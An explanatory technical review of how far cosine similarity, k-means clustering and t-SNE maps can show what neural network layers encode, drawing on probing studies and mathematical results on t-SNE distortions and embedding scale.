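# How reliable clustering and similarity measures are for reading what neural network layers encode

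## What the three methods measure and what "encode" can mean

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are called activations, and the list that a layer produces for one input is the embedding of that input at that layer. An embedding of 1,000 numbers is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, so a collection of photographs becomes a cloud of points whose shape changes from layer to layer. To find out what a layer has learned, researchers often measure how similar pairs of points are, sort the points into clusters, or plot them in two dimensions. If the photographs of dogs form a cluster at the tenth layer, researchers may conclude that that layer "encodes" dogs. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the method computes and on which meaning of "encodes" is intended, since the word has at least three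 in this literature.

### From layers to vectors

Most language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (word pieces or image patches) and keeps a separate vector for each token at every layer. It consists of a stack of blocks, and a typical block updates a token's vector x in two steps:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

The attention step computes a weighted average of content from other tokens and from the token itself, with weights that depend on how well the tokens' vectors match. After the first attention step, the vector at the position of the word "bank" therefore also contains content from the words around it. After attention, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to x, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Norm stands for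 normalisation, which rescales the activations before each step. Some older models, such as the language model BERT, normalise after the addition instead.

Clustering sentences requires one vector per sentence, but a transformer layer produces one per token. The rule for reducing these to a single vector is called the readout. Common choices are the average over all tokens (mean pooling), the vector of the last token, and the vector of CLS, a special summary token that some models place at the start of the input. Convolutional image networks also need a readout because their layers produce a grid of vectors, which analysts usually average over positions. Any result about a layer therefore describes that layer under a particular readout.

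### Similarity, clusters and maps

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1. The threshold for a high value varies between networks, because in some networks even unrelated inputs have embeddings that point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy.

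k-means works on a whole set of embeddings. The user chooses a number k, and the algorithm divides the set into k clusters C₁, …, Cₖ so as to make the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres small:

J = Σⱼ Σ_{x in Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here μⱼ is the mean of cluster j. The usual procedure begins with k starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Different starting centres can lead to different results. The procedure also always returns k clusters, even when the data have no cluster structure.

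The third method, t-SNE, places each data point on a map in two or three dimensions (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008, *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*). It adjusts the locations until points that were close neighbours in the original space are close neighbours on the map. A setting called perplexity determines roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Large distances have little influence on the fit, and the axes of the map have no meaning.

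The silhouette score rates a clustering without using labels. For each point, let a be the mean distance to the other members of its cluster and b the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the average over all points ranges from −1 to 1. The other common scores compare the clusters with known classes. One of these is purity, the fraction of points that belong to the most frequent class in their cluster. The information-retrieval textbook on the Stanford NLP site presents purity as the simple and transparent option.

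Suppose k-means with k = 3 sorts twelve photographs as follows.

| | Cats | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cluster B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cluster C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Purity is (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83, which overstates how well the clusters match the classes. Purity can never fall below the share of the largest class, which is 0.5 here, although the textbook on the Stanford NLP site puts bad clusterings near 0. It also reaches 1 trivially when every point has its own cluster. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs and corrects for chance. Of the 66 possible pairs of photographs, 22 share a cluster, 22 share a class and 14 share both. By chance, about 7.3 pairs (22 × 22/66) would share both, so the ARI is (14 − 7.3)/(22 − 7.3), or 0.45. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same kind of correction to mutual information, the amount by which knowing a point's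 cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. Both adjusted measures are about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

### The first plots of hidden layers

People were plotting hidden layers within a few years of t-SNE's publication. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues listed examples from 2010 onwards in work on music, speech and images. They noted that these plots mostly served as illustration, and they wanted to use such plots as evidence. They trained small image classifiers, ran t-SNE on the activations for 2,000 test images, and measured the "neighbourhood hit", the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that are in the same class as the point. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this rose from 52.78% at the first hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron to 67% at the last.

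Their most striking finding was that each digit appeared as two clusters in the last layer. When the researchers looked at the images, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other, a difference that nobody had labelled. They then preprocessed the images to remove this difference, and test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the multilayer perceptron and by 0.65 for a convolutional network. Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because a plot takes a few minutes and can show structure that no one was looking for, whereas a trained classifier can only detect properties that somebody thought to look for and had labels for.

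The same study gives a reason for caution, because much of the visible order was in the data before the network learned anything. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the neighbourhood hit was 89.12% for the raw pixels and 83.78% for the last hidden layer of a network with random weights. After training, it was 98.36%.

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, examined sixteen layers of a ResNet50 that classifies pictures of clothing. Up to layer 49, images in the class "bag" formed two widely separated clusters, one of purses with a handle standing clear above the bag and the other of clutches and satchels. By about layer 91 the two clusters had joined, and by layer 163 or 173 they looked like one. The later layers may no longer encode the difference, since the training objective did not reward the network for telling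 these kinds of bag apart.

Hoyt and Owen also found, for each class, the direction along which its embeddings varied most, and plotted a histogram of positions along it. At the final layer, the two humps for bags had nearly met, but the images at the two ends still showed clearly different kinds of bag. In the middle layers, the histogram for sandals had two humps, one for flat and one for high-heeled sandals, although the t-SNE plots had shown no clear pair of groups. So a distinction can fade from a t-SNE plot, or never appear in it, while the embeddings still contain it.

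### Three senses of "encoded"

A feature is *decodable* from a layer if a classifier can recover it from the embeddings. The standard tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) defined as softmax(Wh + b) in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The probe multiplies the embedding h by a matrix W, adds b, and converts the results into class probabilities. The analyst trains W and b on labelled examples without changing the network. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The later layers make information about the label easier for a linear rule to read. They cannot contain more of that information than the input did, since each layer computes its output from the previous one alone.

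Whether a feature is decodable depends on the decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a 2026 framework paper, holds that whether information is present depends only on the embeddings and the feature, whereas decodability also depends on which family of decoders the analyst allows and how much error still counts as success. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that fitting a linear decoder to everything assumes something about the format a system uses.

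Decodability also doesn't show that training added the feature because it was useful for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for a matching network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for chance. Much of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a further comparison, starting with random vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy on the same type of network from 82.48% to 61.4%.

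In the second sense, a feature is *prominent* if it accounts for much of the distance between embeddings. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured this with a regression that predicts the embedding from the feature, the reverse of a usual probe. Its R² is the share of the embeddings' variance that the feature explains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this kind of regression an encoding probe. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, yet in the last layer before the output the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%, according to a follow-up, *Representation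 biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A plot of the two directions of greatest variance showed two clean clusters, divided by the easy feature alone.

k-means would also group the points by the easy feature. The total squared distance of the points from their overall mean is fixed, and it is the sum of J, the part within clusters, and a part between clusters. Minimizing J therefore means finding the grouping that explains the largest share of the variance, which is the R² just described. With k = 2, a split by the easy feature explains ten times as much variance as a split by the hard one. Since the two features are independent, the resulting clusters would agree with the hard feature only at chance level.

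Cosine similarity also responds most strongly to prominent features, because the largest components dominate the dot product. t-SNE does too, but it starts only from distances between near neighbours, so a minor feature can still appear on the map if it separates points within a clump.

Clusters can support a claim that a feature is decodable, but not a claim that it isn't. If k-means yields one cluster per class and the clusters match the labels, the centres amount to a linear classifier, because a point lies nearest to centre j when μⱼ · x − ‖μⱼ‖²/2 is largest, and that expression is linear in x. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats clustering as a probe without trainable parameters, at the simplest end of the scale. A poor match supports no conclusion, since the feature may lie in a direction with little variance, where a trained probe would find it easily. Rauber and colleagues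 similarly noted that classes that look poorly separated in their plots are not necessarily hard to separate.

The third sense is causal. A feature is *used* if the network's output depends on it, and testing this requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran such a test on BERT, a model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in the final embeddings, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat the majority guess. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) cut accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.65%. Probes could also easily decode whether a word starts a phrase, with 85.12% accuracy against a majority rate of 59.25%,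 but deleting that information raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%. When BERT had to guess hidden words, a harder task, the same deletion lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The experiment concerns the last step of the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries, but it still separates the two senses of "encode" cleanly. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that a network can use a property only if its embeddings contain that property in extractable form, but that extractability does not guarantee use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing the same gap in human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people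 categorised it.

The share of variance a feature explains is also a poor guide to whether the network uses it. The hard feature in Lampinen's network explained only a twentieth of the variance, but one of the two outputs depended on it entirely. Cosine similarity, k-means and t-SNE cannot detect such dependence because their only input is the embeddings. Replacing every layer above the tenth with one that ignores its input would not change the clusters at the tenth layer.

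## Mathematical results on t-SNE plots

A t-SNE map of a layer usually shows clumps with empty space between them. Since about 2017, mathematicians have studied whether that space measures how well the layer separates the groups, as readers tend to assume. Clusters in the data do appear on the map under certain conditions, but inferring the structure of the data from the map is much less reliable. The way t-SNE converts distances into affinities explains both results.

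### How the algorithm draws a map

t-SNE takes n embeddings x₁, …, xₙ and computes an affinity for every ordered pair:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

The affinities from point i add up to 1, so p(j|i) is the share that goes to point j. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how fast affinity falls with distance. The algorithm chooses it separately for each point so that the perplexity, exp(−Σⱼ p(j|i) ln p(j|i)), equals a value set by the user, often 30. A point whose affinity is spread evenly over 30 neighbours has a perplexity of 30. Because every point must have the same perplexity, points in sparse regions get wider bandwidths than points in dense regions. The algorithm then combines the affinities in both directions into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n.

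Each point also has a location yᵢ on the map, where affinity follows a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls much more slowly at large distances than the Gaussian curve above. A plane has far less room than a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the heavy tail allows moderately distant points to lie well apart. t-SNE adjusts the locations to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

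KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

Close neighbours (large p) that end up far apart on the map (small q) add a lot to this sum. A pair with p near zero adds almost nothing wherever its points land, so large distances in the original data have little influence on the fit.

In the standard procedure, the locations start out random and close together, and every step moves each point as follows:

yᵢ ← yᵢ + h Σⱼ (αpᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ)/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

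The p terms pull neighbours together, and the q terms push all points apart. The step size is h, and α is a multiplier that strengthens the pull during an opening phase called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton set α to 4 for the first 50 steps, and van der Maaten's 2014 implementation used 12 for the first 250. Points form tight clumps in this phase, and the clumps can still move easily. After that, α returns to 1. The divergence has many local minima, so the final map depends partly on where the points start.

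### Proofs that real clusters appear

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase of t-SNE. They assumed that the data consist of clusters and that every pair of points within a cluster has at least a tenth of the affinity it would have if affinity were spread evenly over the cluster. They proved that each cluster then shrinks at an exponential rate to a small ball, whose size depends on how much affinity goes to other clusters. The proof requires αh to be roughly n/10, where α is the exaggeration factor, h is the step size and n is the number of points. By their estimate, the usual settings (α = 12 and h = 200) satisfy this for up to about 20,000 points, and with more points the clusters shrink more slowly.

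Shrinking alone does not guarantee a readable map, because two clusters could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out by also tracking the cluster centres. In their strictest sense, a cluster is visible if each of its points lies at least twice as far from every outside point as from any other member. They proved that, with high probability, every cluster is visible at the end of early exaggeration if squared distances within a cluster are close to a single value, squared distances between clusters exceed that value by a margin that grows with log n, and no cluster is very small.

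Arora and colleagues' guarantee for t-SNE can hold even when the distance between cluster centres is much smaller than the clusters themselves. For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although a typical point lies about d^(1/2) from its centre. With d = 10,000, the centres are 10 apart and the clusters have a radius of 100. Typical squared distances are 20,000 within a cluster and 20,100 between clusters, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.0025. The theorem therefore implies that t-SNE can show clean, separate islands even when points are barely closer to their own cluster's points than to those of other clusters.

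Both proofs describe the map partway through the run. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, note that the theoretical papers let α grow in proportion to n, while practitioners keep it at 12. In Li and Mossel's own trials, the map changed considerably between the end of early exaggeration and the end of the run.

Real data also tend to violate the assumptions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE is not optimized to reveal clusters in data*, tested the separation condition of Arora and colleagues on seven data sets and found violations in all of them. That condition covers every pair of points, so a few stray points can break it. The affinity condition of Linderman and Steinerberger failed more broadly, for 47.97% of within-cluster pairs in a benchmark of handwritten digits and 23.12% in a benchmark of photographed objects. Such failures are expected in large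 clusters. At a perplexity of 30, most of a point's affinity goes to a few dozen neighbours, so most pairs in a cluster of 1,000 points have almost no affinity. The theorems help explain why t-SNE often works, but an analyst can rarely apply them to a particular plot.

### Why a gap does not measure separation

Linderman and Steinerberger inferred that, under their settings, the number of separate clumps on a t-SNE map is a lower bound on the number of clusters in the data. But their argument assumes that the data are clustered, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

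Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*, showed that a t-SNE map is not enough to determine how strongly the data are clustered. The core of their proof is to add the same constant C to every squared distance between two different points. This multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the affinities don't change. The perplexity depends only on the affinities, so the same bandwidths still produce the required value. The rest of the algorithm also uses only the affinities, so it draws the same map if it begins from the same starting locations.

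For example, two large clusters of equal size might have a squared distance of 1 between any two members of the same cluster and 4 between members of different clusters. The distances are then 1 and 2, so the silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.20.

| | Squared distance within clusters | Squared distance between clusters | Silhouette score | Share of variance that the clusters explain |
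|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 60% |
| After adding 100 | 101 | 104 | 0.015 | 1.5% |

The last column follows because the variance of a set of points is half the mean squared distance between them. The difference between the clusters is prominent in the first data set and very minor in the second, yet the two t-SNE maps are identical. A t-SNE map therefore cannot establish that a feature is prominent in a layer.

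The paper's general result, Theorem 3, applies to any data set divided into clusters of at least two points. If the data set has a positive silhouette score, another data set exists with a score arbitrarily close to zero and the same possible t-SNE maps as the original at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues constructed such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

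Multiplying all distances by a constant has no effect either, because the bandwidths scale by the same factor. Bergam and colleagues solve exactly a case with two clusters a distance D apart, where all the points within each cluster coincide. The best map places the clusters √(exp(D²/2σ²) − 1) apart, and the perplexity fixes the ratio D/σ. With 100 points per cluster, the gap is about 10 at a perplexity of 105 and 3 at a perplexity of 135, regardless of D. Other settings change the gap too. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) describes "late exaggeration", which raises α again near the end of the run. On a map of one million digits, setting α to 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps made the clusters contract and stand out more clearly.

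Real data can come close to having a constant C added to every squared distance. Moving each point a distance of √(C/2) along a new axis of its own would add exactly C. Random noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect, because the noise vectors of different points are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring such a constant can be useful, since it filters out noise. When they sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the dimension grew, but the map looked much the same. Ignoring the constant helps an analyst find a weak grouping under noise, but it misleads one who wants to know how far apart a layer places two classes.

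Adding a constant also preserves the order of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. The map of the altered data in the example therefore shows correctly which points are near each other, even though it misrepresents their separation. Because a map can misrepresent separation, wider gaps on the map of a later layer do not show that the layer separates the classes better. The neighbourhood hit that Rauber and colleagues used to compare layers is safer here because it counts neighbours and ignores the width of gaps.

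Many analysts first reduce the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variance. The invariance is then no longer exact. Bergam and colleagues tested this case with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, and data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar t-SNE plots.

### Unstable maps

Theorem 5 in the same paper addresses the opposite problem, where nearly identical data produce different maps. Rescaling the distances or adding a constant to their squares does not change the affinities, so one can shrink all the distances in a data set and then add a constant to bring every squared distance close to 1. Any map that t-SNE can produce can therefore come from points that are almost equidistant, so two completely different maps can come from data sets whose squared distances differ by less than 1%.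 Bergam and colleagues drew several such maps of 200 points. They designed these small differences, so the theorem does not imply that a random disturbance would have the same effect. Still, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and the shape of the map then depends on small differences between them.

Li and Mossel studied the optimal map of such data. If all points are exactly equidistant, the divergence is smallest when the map puts them all in the same place. They proved a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere with a fixed bandwidth, where the optimum squeezes almost all the points into a tiny region. Cutting a thin band out of the sphere leaves two separate caps, and the reasoning of Arora and colleagues implies that t-SNE should show these as two clusters. Li and Mossel suggest that the map can both collapse and show two clusters, because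 the caps may separate within the tiny region, and their trials mostly support this. They also consider that t-SNE may stop at a local minimum more informative than the true optimum. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) cites related work that attributes the method's success to the attraction and repulsion in the individual steps rather than to the quantity they minimise.

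Random starting positions can cause false breaks in a t-SNE plot, even with very simple data. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with its default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start left parts of the line interlocked after the early exaggeration phase, and later steps could not untangle them. With much stronger exaggeration and smaller steps, the early exaggeration phase recovered the line.

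Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, studied data that look the same in every direction from the centre. They constructed infinitely many maps in which the forces on all points balance, and some of these maps show clusters that the data lack. Their main theorem depends on two unproven conjectures. Even where the forces balance, t-SNE may not settle on the map, because the slightest disturbance could move the points away from it.

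### Inserted points and outliers

Adding a single point to a dataset can make two real clusters disappear from its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two groups clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot hardly changed. In high dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than those points are to each other. For n equidistant points with squared distances of 1, the squared distance from each point to the mean is 1/2 − 1/(2n). The new point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, which reduces the affinity between real neighbours.

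At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues proved that, at this setting, adding one suitably placed point to each of two data sets can give them exactly the same possible t-SNE maps, even though one had no clusters and the other had a silhouette score of 0.42. The effect was smaller at ordinary settings, in a test on the language model RoBERTa's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles, could still halve the map's silhouette score with respect to the topics. Nobody would add so many of these points by accident, but an analyst might well include the overall average of the embeddings as a reference point.

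Extreme outliers, by contrast, barely show on t-SNE plots. However far away a point lies, its affinities still add up to 1, so some of the other points always pull it towards them. Theorem 9 in the paper shows that, for large data sets, the gap between one point and all the others on a finished map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the others (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 bank customers' transactions that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. If a layer gives a few inputs extremely unusual embeddings, a t-SNE map may therefore place them at the edge of an ordinary cluster.

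### Clusters and neighbours that the map loses

Clusters can also fail to appear in a t-SNE plot when no points have been inserted. Yang and colleagues assembled five data sets of between 58,000 and 11 million points, including sensor readings from the space shuttle and simulated particle collisions. They computed the affinities for each data set and sorted the points by known cluster. High affinities were concentrated within clusters, so t-SNE's input contained the information it needed. Yet the maps showed a single ball, a tangle or a diamond of many small fragments.

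For the three smallest data sets, Yang and colleagues varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and tried two other optimisation methods. These often achieved a lower KL divergence, but the clusters did not become any clearer. Another technique, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters, even though its maps had a higher KL divergence than t-SNE's. This suggests that the problem is t-SNE's objective, not a failure to minimise it. However, none of the five data sets came from a neural network, and they were much larger than most samples of embeddings. Even a perplexity of 150 covers less than 0.3% of 58,000 points, which may be why large clusters broke into fragments.

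A flat map cannot preserve the neighbours in every dataset. Suppose we want all neighbours to lie closer than a distance r and all other pairs to lie at least r apart. This is impossible in the plane if a point has six neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. At least two of the six must lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the central point, so they are less than r apart. The mean that Bergam and colleagues added to their data is an extreme case, since it was the nearest neighbour of most of the 400 points.

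Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved a general version. They represented a data set as a graph that connects neighbouring points, and asked how many dimensions a map needs to keep neighbours close and other pairs apart. For nearly all graphs with n points, the required number of dimensions grows in proportion to log n, even if the map is allowed to be somewhat imprecise. Graphs in which every point has only a few neighbours typically need almost as many dimensions, and pronounced clusters do not remove the problem. However, the theorem is about typical graphs, and embeddings from a trained network are unlikely to resemble a random graph. It shows that two-dimensional maps usually misplace some neighbours, but does not estimate how many a particular map misplaces.

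### The case for t-SNE and the choice of settings

The most direct recent defence of t-SNE plots comes from biology, where researchers use them to show gene activity in individual cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, objected that it is "unclear which properties will be preserved or displayed" and that apparent clusters and connections may be arbitrary distortions. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this criticism relied on unsuitable measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and the related method UMAP do not preserve high-dimensional distances, but they measured how well the plots preserved neighbourhoods and known classes, and found that the plots contain biologically relevant information.

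This defence is compatible with most of the mathematics above. An added constant distorts separation but preserves the order of neighbours, and a map can misplace some neighbours while most points still lie among members of their own class. An analyst who only wants to know which inputs a layer represents similarly may learn much from a t-SNE map. However, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners frequently use the maps to study relationships between clusters, even though the distances between clusters on the map often misrepresent the data.

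Better settings can solve part of the problem. Random starting locations are known to cause false breaks, and a common alternative is to start from the first two principal components of the data. Haridas and Murray cite Kobak and Linderman's 2021 paper on this subject, *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*. Drawing the map at several perplexities and from several starting points also helps, because a clump that appears in only one version is probably an artefact. Very high perplexities are uninformative. Once the perplexity reaches n − 1, all affinities are equal and the best map is a single dot.

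Varying the settings cannot reveal an exaggerated gap, because the impostor data sets have the same maps at every perplexity. Analysts can detect one by computing the silhouette score, or the share of variance that the clusters explain, on the original embeddings. In the worked example, either number would distinguish the two data sets. Analysts can also count how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the embedding space are still its neighbours on the map. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) offers a way to flag points with doubtful positions and use them to choose settings, and *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) provides two diagnostic scores as a software package. PCA plots are better than t-SNE plots for examining outliers.

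Whether a second clustering method can independently confirm the clusters in a t-SNE plot depends on the method. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that t-SNE's early exaggeration phase, under their settings, behaves like spectral clustering, which groups points using the eigenvectors of a matrix of affinities. They warn against using the two to verify each other, since they may agree only because they perform nearly the same calculation.

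## How cosine similarity and k-means respond to scale, offset and averaging

k-means and cosine similarity work on the embeddings themselves, so they avoid the distortions of a two-dimensional map. However, they respond to properties of the embeddings that may have nothing to do with what a layer has learned. The table lists four changes to a set of embeddings, none of which adds or removes information.

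| Change | Best k-means clusters | Cosine similarities | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the whole set about the origin | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all coordinates by the same positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply a single coordinate by a positive number | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Add the same vector to every embedding | Same | Can change | Same |

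The last column assumes the analyst retrains the probe after the change, without a penalty on large weights. The new weights then compensate for the change exactly.

### How large coordinates determine the clusters

In a simple example, four embeddings lie at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the feature of interest is the sign of the second coordinate. With k = 2, splitting them by the first coordinate puts the cluster centres at (10, 0) and (−10, 0). Each point is then 1 away from its centre, so J, the quantity that k-means tries to minimise, is 4. Splitting them by the second coordinate puts the centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and J is 4 × 10², or 400. The best clustering therefore follows the first coordinate and carries no information about the feature, although a linear probe can read the feature perfectly from the second coordinate. Cosine similarity is just as misleading.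 It is −0.98 for (10, 1) and (−10, 1), which share the feature, and 0.98 for (10, 1) and (10, −1), which do not.

k-means can still arrive at the second split by accident. If the starting centres are (10, 1) and (10, −1), the algorithm settles on the split with J = 400 and stays there. But analysts usually run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest J, which in this case discards the clusters that match the feature.

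Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found a real case of this problem in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They gave 21 language models the same sentences in ten languages and tested several measures of how far the languages share representations. One measure keeps only the directions that cover 98% of the variance, fits a Gaussian to each language's tokens, and computes the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. This share reached 90% in Qwen3-8B, at a layer where only two directions covered 98% of the variance. In the layers where the share was high, probes on the discarded directions identified the language with 96–99% accuracy, while probes on the retained directions did no better than chance. A high share can therefore suggest that the model hardly distinguishes the languages,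 even when language can be decoded from the low-variance directions that the measure discards.

The same measure also failed in the opposite direction. It was only 3% in XGLM-4.5B, where variance was spread over more than a thousand directions, and 79% in BLOOM-7.1B, although XGLM-4.5B transferred skills between languages almost as well. Across the 21 models, a measure based on each token's five nearest neighbours in the full space had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer between languages, compared with 0.52 for the measure based on high-variance directions.

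### Standardisation and data without clusters

A common remedy for unequal scales is standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The four points become (±1, ±1), and the split on the feature of interest now ties with the other split at J = 4, so the starting centres decide which one k-means returns. In a space with 1,000 standardised coordinates, a feature confined to one coordinate explains at most 0.1% of the variance, and k-means will rarely find it.

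Standardisation also rescales each coordinate separately, whereas a network can represent a feature along any direction. If we rotate the four original points by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5. Standardisation then divides both by the same number, and k-means again splits the points by the larger feature. Sphering, also called whitening, equalises the variance along every direction and would restore the tie. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns that neither step is always desirable. When all variables use the same measurement scale, it may be right for a variable that varies little to have little influence. In embeddings, equalising the variance also amplifies directions that contain only noise.

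Dividing by the standard deviation can also make clusters harder to find, because a coordinate that separates two groups widely has a large standard deviation as a result and is shrunk more than others. *Pooled variable scaling for cluster analysis* (2019) proposes dividing by the spread within groups instead, which it estimates by clustering each variable separately. Cordeiro de Amorim and Makarenkov (2020), in *Improving cluster recovery with feature rescaling factors*, similarly give more weight to variables that are relevant to the clusters, and their method outperformed ordinary scaling in simulations. These methods help find whatever groups exist, but the groups may still reflect a different feature from the one of interest.

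K-means may also return groups that don't exist in the data. If a layer's embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in the middle. The two halves explain 75% of the variance and have a silhouette score of about 0.63, higher than the 0.5 for the two real clusters in the earlier t-SNE example. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) recommends testing for cluster structure before applying a clustering algorithm.

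### The scaling freedom of learned embeddings

Training may not determine the scale of a coordinate. Suppose a layer produces h and the next layer computes Wh. If we multiply the first coordinate of h by 10 and divide the first column of W by 10, Wh and all later computations stay the same, but the cosine similarities between the layer's embeddings change. For example, the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 raises it to 0.995, and multiplying by 0.1 lowers it to 0.10. Rescaling can also change the clusters. If we multiply the first coordinate of the four points by 0.05, k-means finds the feature it previously missed.

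Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this freedom in linear models that recommend products. The data are a table X of users and the items they have chosen, and the model approximates X by XABᵀ. The rows of B are the item embeddings, and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. Two common training objectives are:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

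‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first term measures the approximation error, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values. The first objective depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ, so multiplying each column of A by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number changes neither the objective nor the model's predictions. The same predictions are therefore compatible with many different sets of cosine similarities. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of scale makes the cosine between any two different items zero, and another makes the cosines between users exactly those of the raw data.

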